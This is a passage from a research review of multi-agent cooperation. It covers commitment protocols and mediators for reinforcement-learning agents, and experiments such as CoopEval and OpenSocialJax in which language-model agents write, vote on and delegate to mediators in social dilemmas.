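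The row of cells needs a separate check because Zhu and colleagues list 30 updates per training iteration there, compared with one in the prisoner's dilemma. If those updates reused the same batch of experience, most of them used data from outdated policies. The agents with the commitment protocol had the same setting and still learned to cooperate, so the setting can't be the whole explanation unless the mediators were more sensitive to it.

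No other independent re-run of either method appears to exist. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's mediator is the closest extension, but it does not test the constraints because its agents cannot refuse.

### Agreement without a mediator

In the commitment protocol, where a plan binds only if everyone accepts it, each agent learns three policies: what to propose for itself, whether to accept the combined plan, and what to do if there is no agreement. No third party chooses the actions, but the environment has to enforce the agreement.

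For a proposed plan m, let A(m) be the probability that every agent accepts. The expected value of the plan to agent i is

A(m) × Q_i(m) + [1 − A(m)] × Q_i(no agreement)

where Q_i is the agent's expected return. A change in an agent's proposal affects both the value of the plan and the probability that the others accept it. An ordinary independent learner would have to discover the second effect from its rewards. Under this protocol, agents use the others' acceptance policies, or estimates of them, to calculate how a different proposal would change the chance of agreement. Because accepting is a yes-or-no decision, Zhu and colleagues use a smooth approximation of it to make this calculation possible.

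In their prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other agent proposes to cooperate and both will defect if there is no agreement. An agent that also proposes to cooperate expects a payoff of −2 plus the probability that the other accepts. If it proposes to defect instead, it expects −2 plus twice the probability that the other accepts that plan. Proposing to cooperate is better only if the other agent is more than twice as likely to accept it. An untrained agent may accept both plans equally often, which makes proposing to defect the better choice. With training, the other agent learns to reject that plan, because it gets −3 by accepting and −2 by refusing, and proposing to cooperate becomes better.

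Zhu and colleagues also added a penalty for proposing plans that leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. The penalty's weight is fixed, unlike the constrained mediator's weights. They argue that the penalty preserves the agents' self-interest, since each can still reject a plan. But it makes agents consider others' losses when they write proposals, which a purely selfish agent would do only to win acceptance.

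The agents also use more information than independent learners. In the centralised version, they have access to each other's policies during training. In the decentralised version, they estimate those policies and use the others' rewards to estimate their returns. Both versions reached cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though the decentralised one fluctuated more during training. The comparison with the mediators therefore does not show whether the protocol or the additional information caused the difference.

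### What happens when one agent refuses

Requiring everyone's consent removes the benefit of staying out, because if one agent rejects the plan, the others don't contribute either. Unlike the constrained mediator, a mediator using this rule doesn't have to learn a precise probability of contributing to remove that benefit.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the protocol's public goods results, described earlier, over five runs and did not test the mediators on this game. Training took longer in larger groups, but the time grew much more slowly than the number of possible plans:

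| Number of agents | Possible joint plans | Training time | Gain per contributor in the smallest plan that benefits all contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 hours | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 hours | 0.50 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 hours | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 hours | 0.05 |

Total reward also varied more with ten agents, by ±0.143 compared with at most ±0.004 in the smaller groups.

Reaching unanimous agreement could be difficult early in training. If each of ten agents accepts half the time, a plan takes effect on average once in 1,024 attempts. The agents can still learn what a plan is worth because they can also learn from independent play. Their value estimates depend on the actions taken, not on whether an agreement required them.

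A single refusal cancels the plan for every agent. Zhu and colleagues describe their agents as robust to irrational partners because the agents reject harmful plans and defect instead. This protects each agent from exploitation, but one agent that always refuses can also prevent nine others from cooperating.

A mediator can preserve some cooperation among the rest. If one agent stays out, it can contribute for each of the N − 1 members with a probability of at most N(n − 1) / (n(N − 1)) before refusing becomes worthwhile. The share of full cooperation that survives is therefore

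(N − 1)/N × N(n − 1)/(n(N − 1)) = (n − 1)/n

This share doesn't depend on group size. It is one-third with the multiplier of 1.5 that Zhu and colleagues used, half with a multiplier of 2, and 80% with 5. With three agents and a multiplier of 1.5, however, the remaining two only break even by contributing, so they have no reason to continue.

The difference matters most when refusals are accidental. If each of ten agents mistakenly refuses 1% of the time, about 10% of unanimous agreements fail and lose all their benefits. With a multiplier of 2, an ideal mediator would roughly halve this loss.

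*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) limits the effect of a refusal in another way. Its independent learners represent countries that propose and evaluate agreements, then choose climate policies. The agreements are bilateral, so a refusal affects one pair of countries and leaves other agreements in place. They are also non-binding, so countries can accept an agreement without complying with it.

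## Language-model agents choosing whether to delegate

Language-model agents can read a mediator's rules before deciding whether to delegate, whereas the learning agents in the earlier experiments had to learn the value of delegating from their rewards. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues had language-model agents write the mediators and vote on them. The agents' average score rose from 7% of the way from universal defection to full cooperation without a mediator to 70% with one. The score with a mediator was only 47% in the one three-player game, where agents can free-ride on a coalition. Nobody appears to have offered such agents a mediator in Cleanup or Harvest, where current models free-ride and over-harvest without one.

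### Mediators written as tables

Nobody trained these mediators. Each is a short table that gives one action for every possible number of delegating agents, and the mediator plays that action for all of them. An agent makes three decisions:

1. It reads the payoffs and proposes a table.
2. It sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The table with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties.
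3. It sees the winning table and chooses between delegating and the game's ordinary actions. It may give percentages instead of a single choice, in which case the software draws the action.

Tewolde and colleagues prompt each agent to maximise its own points. They label the actions A0 and A1 and do not name the game, so that agents have to reason instead of recalling a known answer. But an agent can still recognise the game from its payoffs. In one response that they reproduce, Gemini 3 Flash identifies the prisoner's dilemma and calculates that defection is dominant.

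The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played four one-shot dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. In the trust game, one player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Every combination of models played each game three times.

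### Which tables work with three players

The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5. Payoffs include the 1 point each player starts with, so everyone gets 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. A player who contributes nothing while the other two contribute gets 2.

There are eight possible tables. Four of them withhold even when all three players delegate, so they cannot produce full cooperation. The other four differ in how they treat incomplete coalitions:

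| One delegates | Two delegate | Three delegate | Third player's payoff from joining two delegators | Third player's payoff from withholding instead | Delegating compared with withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Withhold | Contribute | 1.5 | 1 | Better if both others delegate, otherwise equal |
| Contribute | Withhold | Contribute | 1.5 | 1 | Better if both others delegate, otherwise worse |
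| Withhold | Contribute | Contribute | 1.5 | 2 | Worse if both others delegate, otherwise equal |
| Contribute | Contribute | Contribute | 1.5 | 2 | Always worse |

Full delegation is an equilibrium only if the mediator withholds when exactly two agents delegate. Under the first table, the mediator contributes only if all three delegate, so delegating never leaves an agent worse off, even if it isn't sure what the others will do. If the middle entry is changed so that the mediator also contributes for two delegators, delegating never makes an agent better off.

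The correct table requires no sacrifice, because two contributors only break even at this multiplier. A good mediator should therefore be easier to write here than in the three-agent game of Ivanov and colleagues, where a coalition of two gained by contributing.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium of the whole procedure, including the voting. In that equilibrium, each agent proposes the first table, approves only that table and delegates only to it. Universal defection is also an equilibrium.

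### Results by game

The scores below run from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. For single games, the figures are the reported average payoffs converted to this scale. As in *Get It in Writing*, contracts are payments that depend on the players' actions and that everyone must accept.

| | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
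| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Public goods, three players | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.70** | **0.80** |

Contracts did better than mediation overall, almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the three two-player games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation averaged 0.77.

Adding a third player makes unanimous delegation less likely even if nothing else changes. If cooperation requires everyone to delegate and agents decide independently, the score of 0.83 in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to each agent delegating 91% of the time. Three agents with the same rate would all delegate 76% of the time, well above the 0.47 in the public goods game. The agents must also have had worse tables in that game or been less willing to delegate.

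In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed tables would have made it an equilibrium for every player to delegate, with full cooperation as the result. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. In the public goods game, proposals from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 tended to fail. A table filled in at random would meet the same standard a quarter of the time in either the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game.

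But a group needs only one good proposal, provided that it wins the vote. Only one in 27 match-ups consists entirely of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 agents, so nearly every group included a model that usually proposed a workable table. Choosing a workable table seems to have been harder. In most settings, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation in the public goods game was one of two exceptions, which suggests that agents agreed less often there.

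GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B then delegated to the winner inconsistently. Under the correct table, one refusal returns everyone to a payoff of 1. At least one of these two models is in 56% of pairs and 70% of groups of three.

Contracts avoid part of this difficulty because no agent can stay outside a contract and still benefit from it. A mediator offers the same protection only if its table has the right middle entry. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as withholding, no matter what the others did. But contracts also moved a lot of reward between players. Claude averaged 0.85 in that game, less than it would have got under universal defection, though its result varied widely between repetitions. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have got under full cooperation. Under mediation, all six averages lay between 1.06 and 1.33.

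### Why some models refused

Across the four games, the scores under mediation were as follows:

| Model | Average score with mediation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 |

In the public goods game, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B delegated least reliably and earned the least (1.06 and 1.16), while Claude and both versions of Gemini each earned 1.33. If the two had been free-riding successfully, they would have earned more than the others, so most of their refusals to delegate look like mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was dominant and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

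Some exploitation did occur in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2, but Claude averaged 2.08 under mediation, so it must sometimes have received the 3 that a defector gets against a cooperator. A badly written mediator can make this possible. In one of the example prompts in *CoopEval*, the winning mediator cooperates whether one player delegates or both do, so delegating to it is the same as cooperating unconditionally.

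This makes the opt-in rate hard to interpret, because refusing such a mediator is the right choice for a selfish agent. A cleaner test would give every group the same table but assign some groups a mediator that contributes only when three agents delegate, and others a mediator that also contributes when two do. An agent that understands its incentives should accept the first mediator and, if it expects the others to delegate, refuse the second. Tewolde also cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that whether mediation succeeds may depend on the procedure for proposing and voting.

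### Selection among models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned more. The simulation started with equal shares of all six models and adjusted them over 1,000 steps. With mediation, the average score rose to 1.00. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02, because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, disappeared from the population.

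No model changes its behaviour in this simulation. Selection is also so strong that a model earning a constant 0.05 less than another would end with under 1% of the other's share. The perfect score shows that the surviving models cooperate with each other when they have a mediator, but it doesn't show that the weaker models would learn to cooperate.

The simulation also provides a limited test of whether other agents can exploit the survivors. Each of the six models played the public goods game against the final population. An agent that free-rode on two contributors would get 2, but none of the models averaged more than the 1.5 that each player gets under full cooperation. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.39, Qwen3-30B 1.27 and GPT-4o 1.16. An agent trained specifically to exploit the others might do better, but *CoopEval* leaves testing such agents to future work.

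Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of which agent to deploy as a game and argue that this game needs a mediator too. In these simulations, a mediator in the underlying game was enough to lead users who cared only about their own score to choose models that cooperated.

None of the six entrants is a current model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models tended to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when agents prioritised individual gain. Mediation may reverse that pattern. GPT-4o, the oldest model in *CoopEval*, was the most cooperative without a mediator and the least successful with one. Models that pursue their own interest more consistently should be better at recognising when delegating benefits them, but this is a guess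 until someone repeats the experiment with current models. Each match-up had only three repetitions, so only the aggregate results provide much evidence.

### Current models in Cleanup without a mediator

In *OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, in a long game played by teams of five copies of the same model. The game is a variant of Cleanup in which agents must also discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. They cannot communicate, and each sees only its own reward. The map stays the same for all five trials, and agents carry their notes from one trial to the next. Each model played with three different maps and sets of tool rules.

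To measure how widely a team shared the cleaning, the researchers calculated an effective number of cleaners,

1 / Σ s_i²

where s_i is agent i's share of the waste cleared. If all five agents clean equally, the result is 5. If one does 60% of the work and the others 10% each, it is 2.5. This number fell over the five trials for nearly every model.

Concentrated cleaning can reflect either free-riding or an efficient division of labour, so Guo and colleagues compared the total amount of cleaning in the second and fifth trials. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level, and their rewards stayed about the same or rose, which is consistent with specialisation. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in the fifth trial and earned less. A lack of knowledge about the tools cannot explain this decline, because by the end of the second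 trial the agents had learned nearly all the tool rules they would ever know. Their notes, including those described earlier, suggest free-riding instead.

Five different models then played together in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies.

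The game's Schelling diagram helps explain why one agent might go on cleaning. An agent told to care about the group earned more alongside four selfish agents than a selfish agent earned in a group of five selfish agents, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, the game has greed, because agents have a selfish reason to let another agent clean, but not fear, because an agent has a selfish reason to clean if nobody else will.

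In the Harvest variant, where both greed and fear encourage defection, every team stripped the orchard before the trial ended, though the Claude team made it last longest. In the mixed team, Claude's agent gave up on restraint, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". A mediator acting for only some of the agents would face the same problem, because the other agents could eat the apples its members left for regrowth.

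### What a mediator for these games would need

*OpenSocialJax* has no mediator, and *CoopEval* leaves sequential social dilemmas to future work. According to the survey of earlier work in *CoopEval*, researchers have tried contracts between language-model agents in such games, but not mediators.

The closest experiment with many rounds is a simulated marketplace in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Agents propose mediator designs and vote on them, and the two parties to each trade then decide separately whether to delegate it. If both do, the mediator carries out the trade and neither can cheat. If only one does, the mediator follows the winning design's rule for that case while the other party acts freely. Agents read in the voting prompt that cancelling a trade when only one party delegates prevents exploitation, a hint that agents in *CoopEval*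 did not get. Each trade also has only two parties, so no third agent can free-ride on their agreement.

A table that gives every delegator the same action would work badly in Cleanup. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a simplified version in which four agents can send messages and then choose, in each of 30 rounds, to harvest or clean. Those who harvest split the available apples. If all four delegate, a mediator that has them all clean leaves them with no apples that round, and one that has them all harvest lets pollution build up until the apples disappear. A useful table would have to specify how many delegators clean and how they take turns.

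The agents writing the mediator's rules would also have to decide what it does when some players refuse to delegate. In the public goods game in *CoopEval*, two delegators lose nothing if the mediator withholds their contributions. In Cleanup, however, a mediator that stops cleaning after one refusal may leave its own members without apples, so the agents might be tempted to tolerate free-riders.

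The five-trial format of *OpenSocialJax* would suit an experiment on this. By the third trial, the agents know most of the tool rules they will ever learn. Offering the mediator only from that point would make them less likely to delegate just because of its skill, an explanation that the two-agent Cleanup experiment did not rule out. Each agent could then decide before every remaining trial whether to delegate, and record its reasons in its notes.
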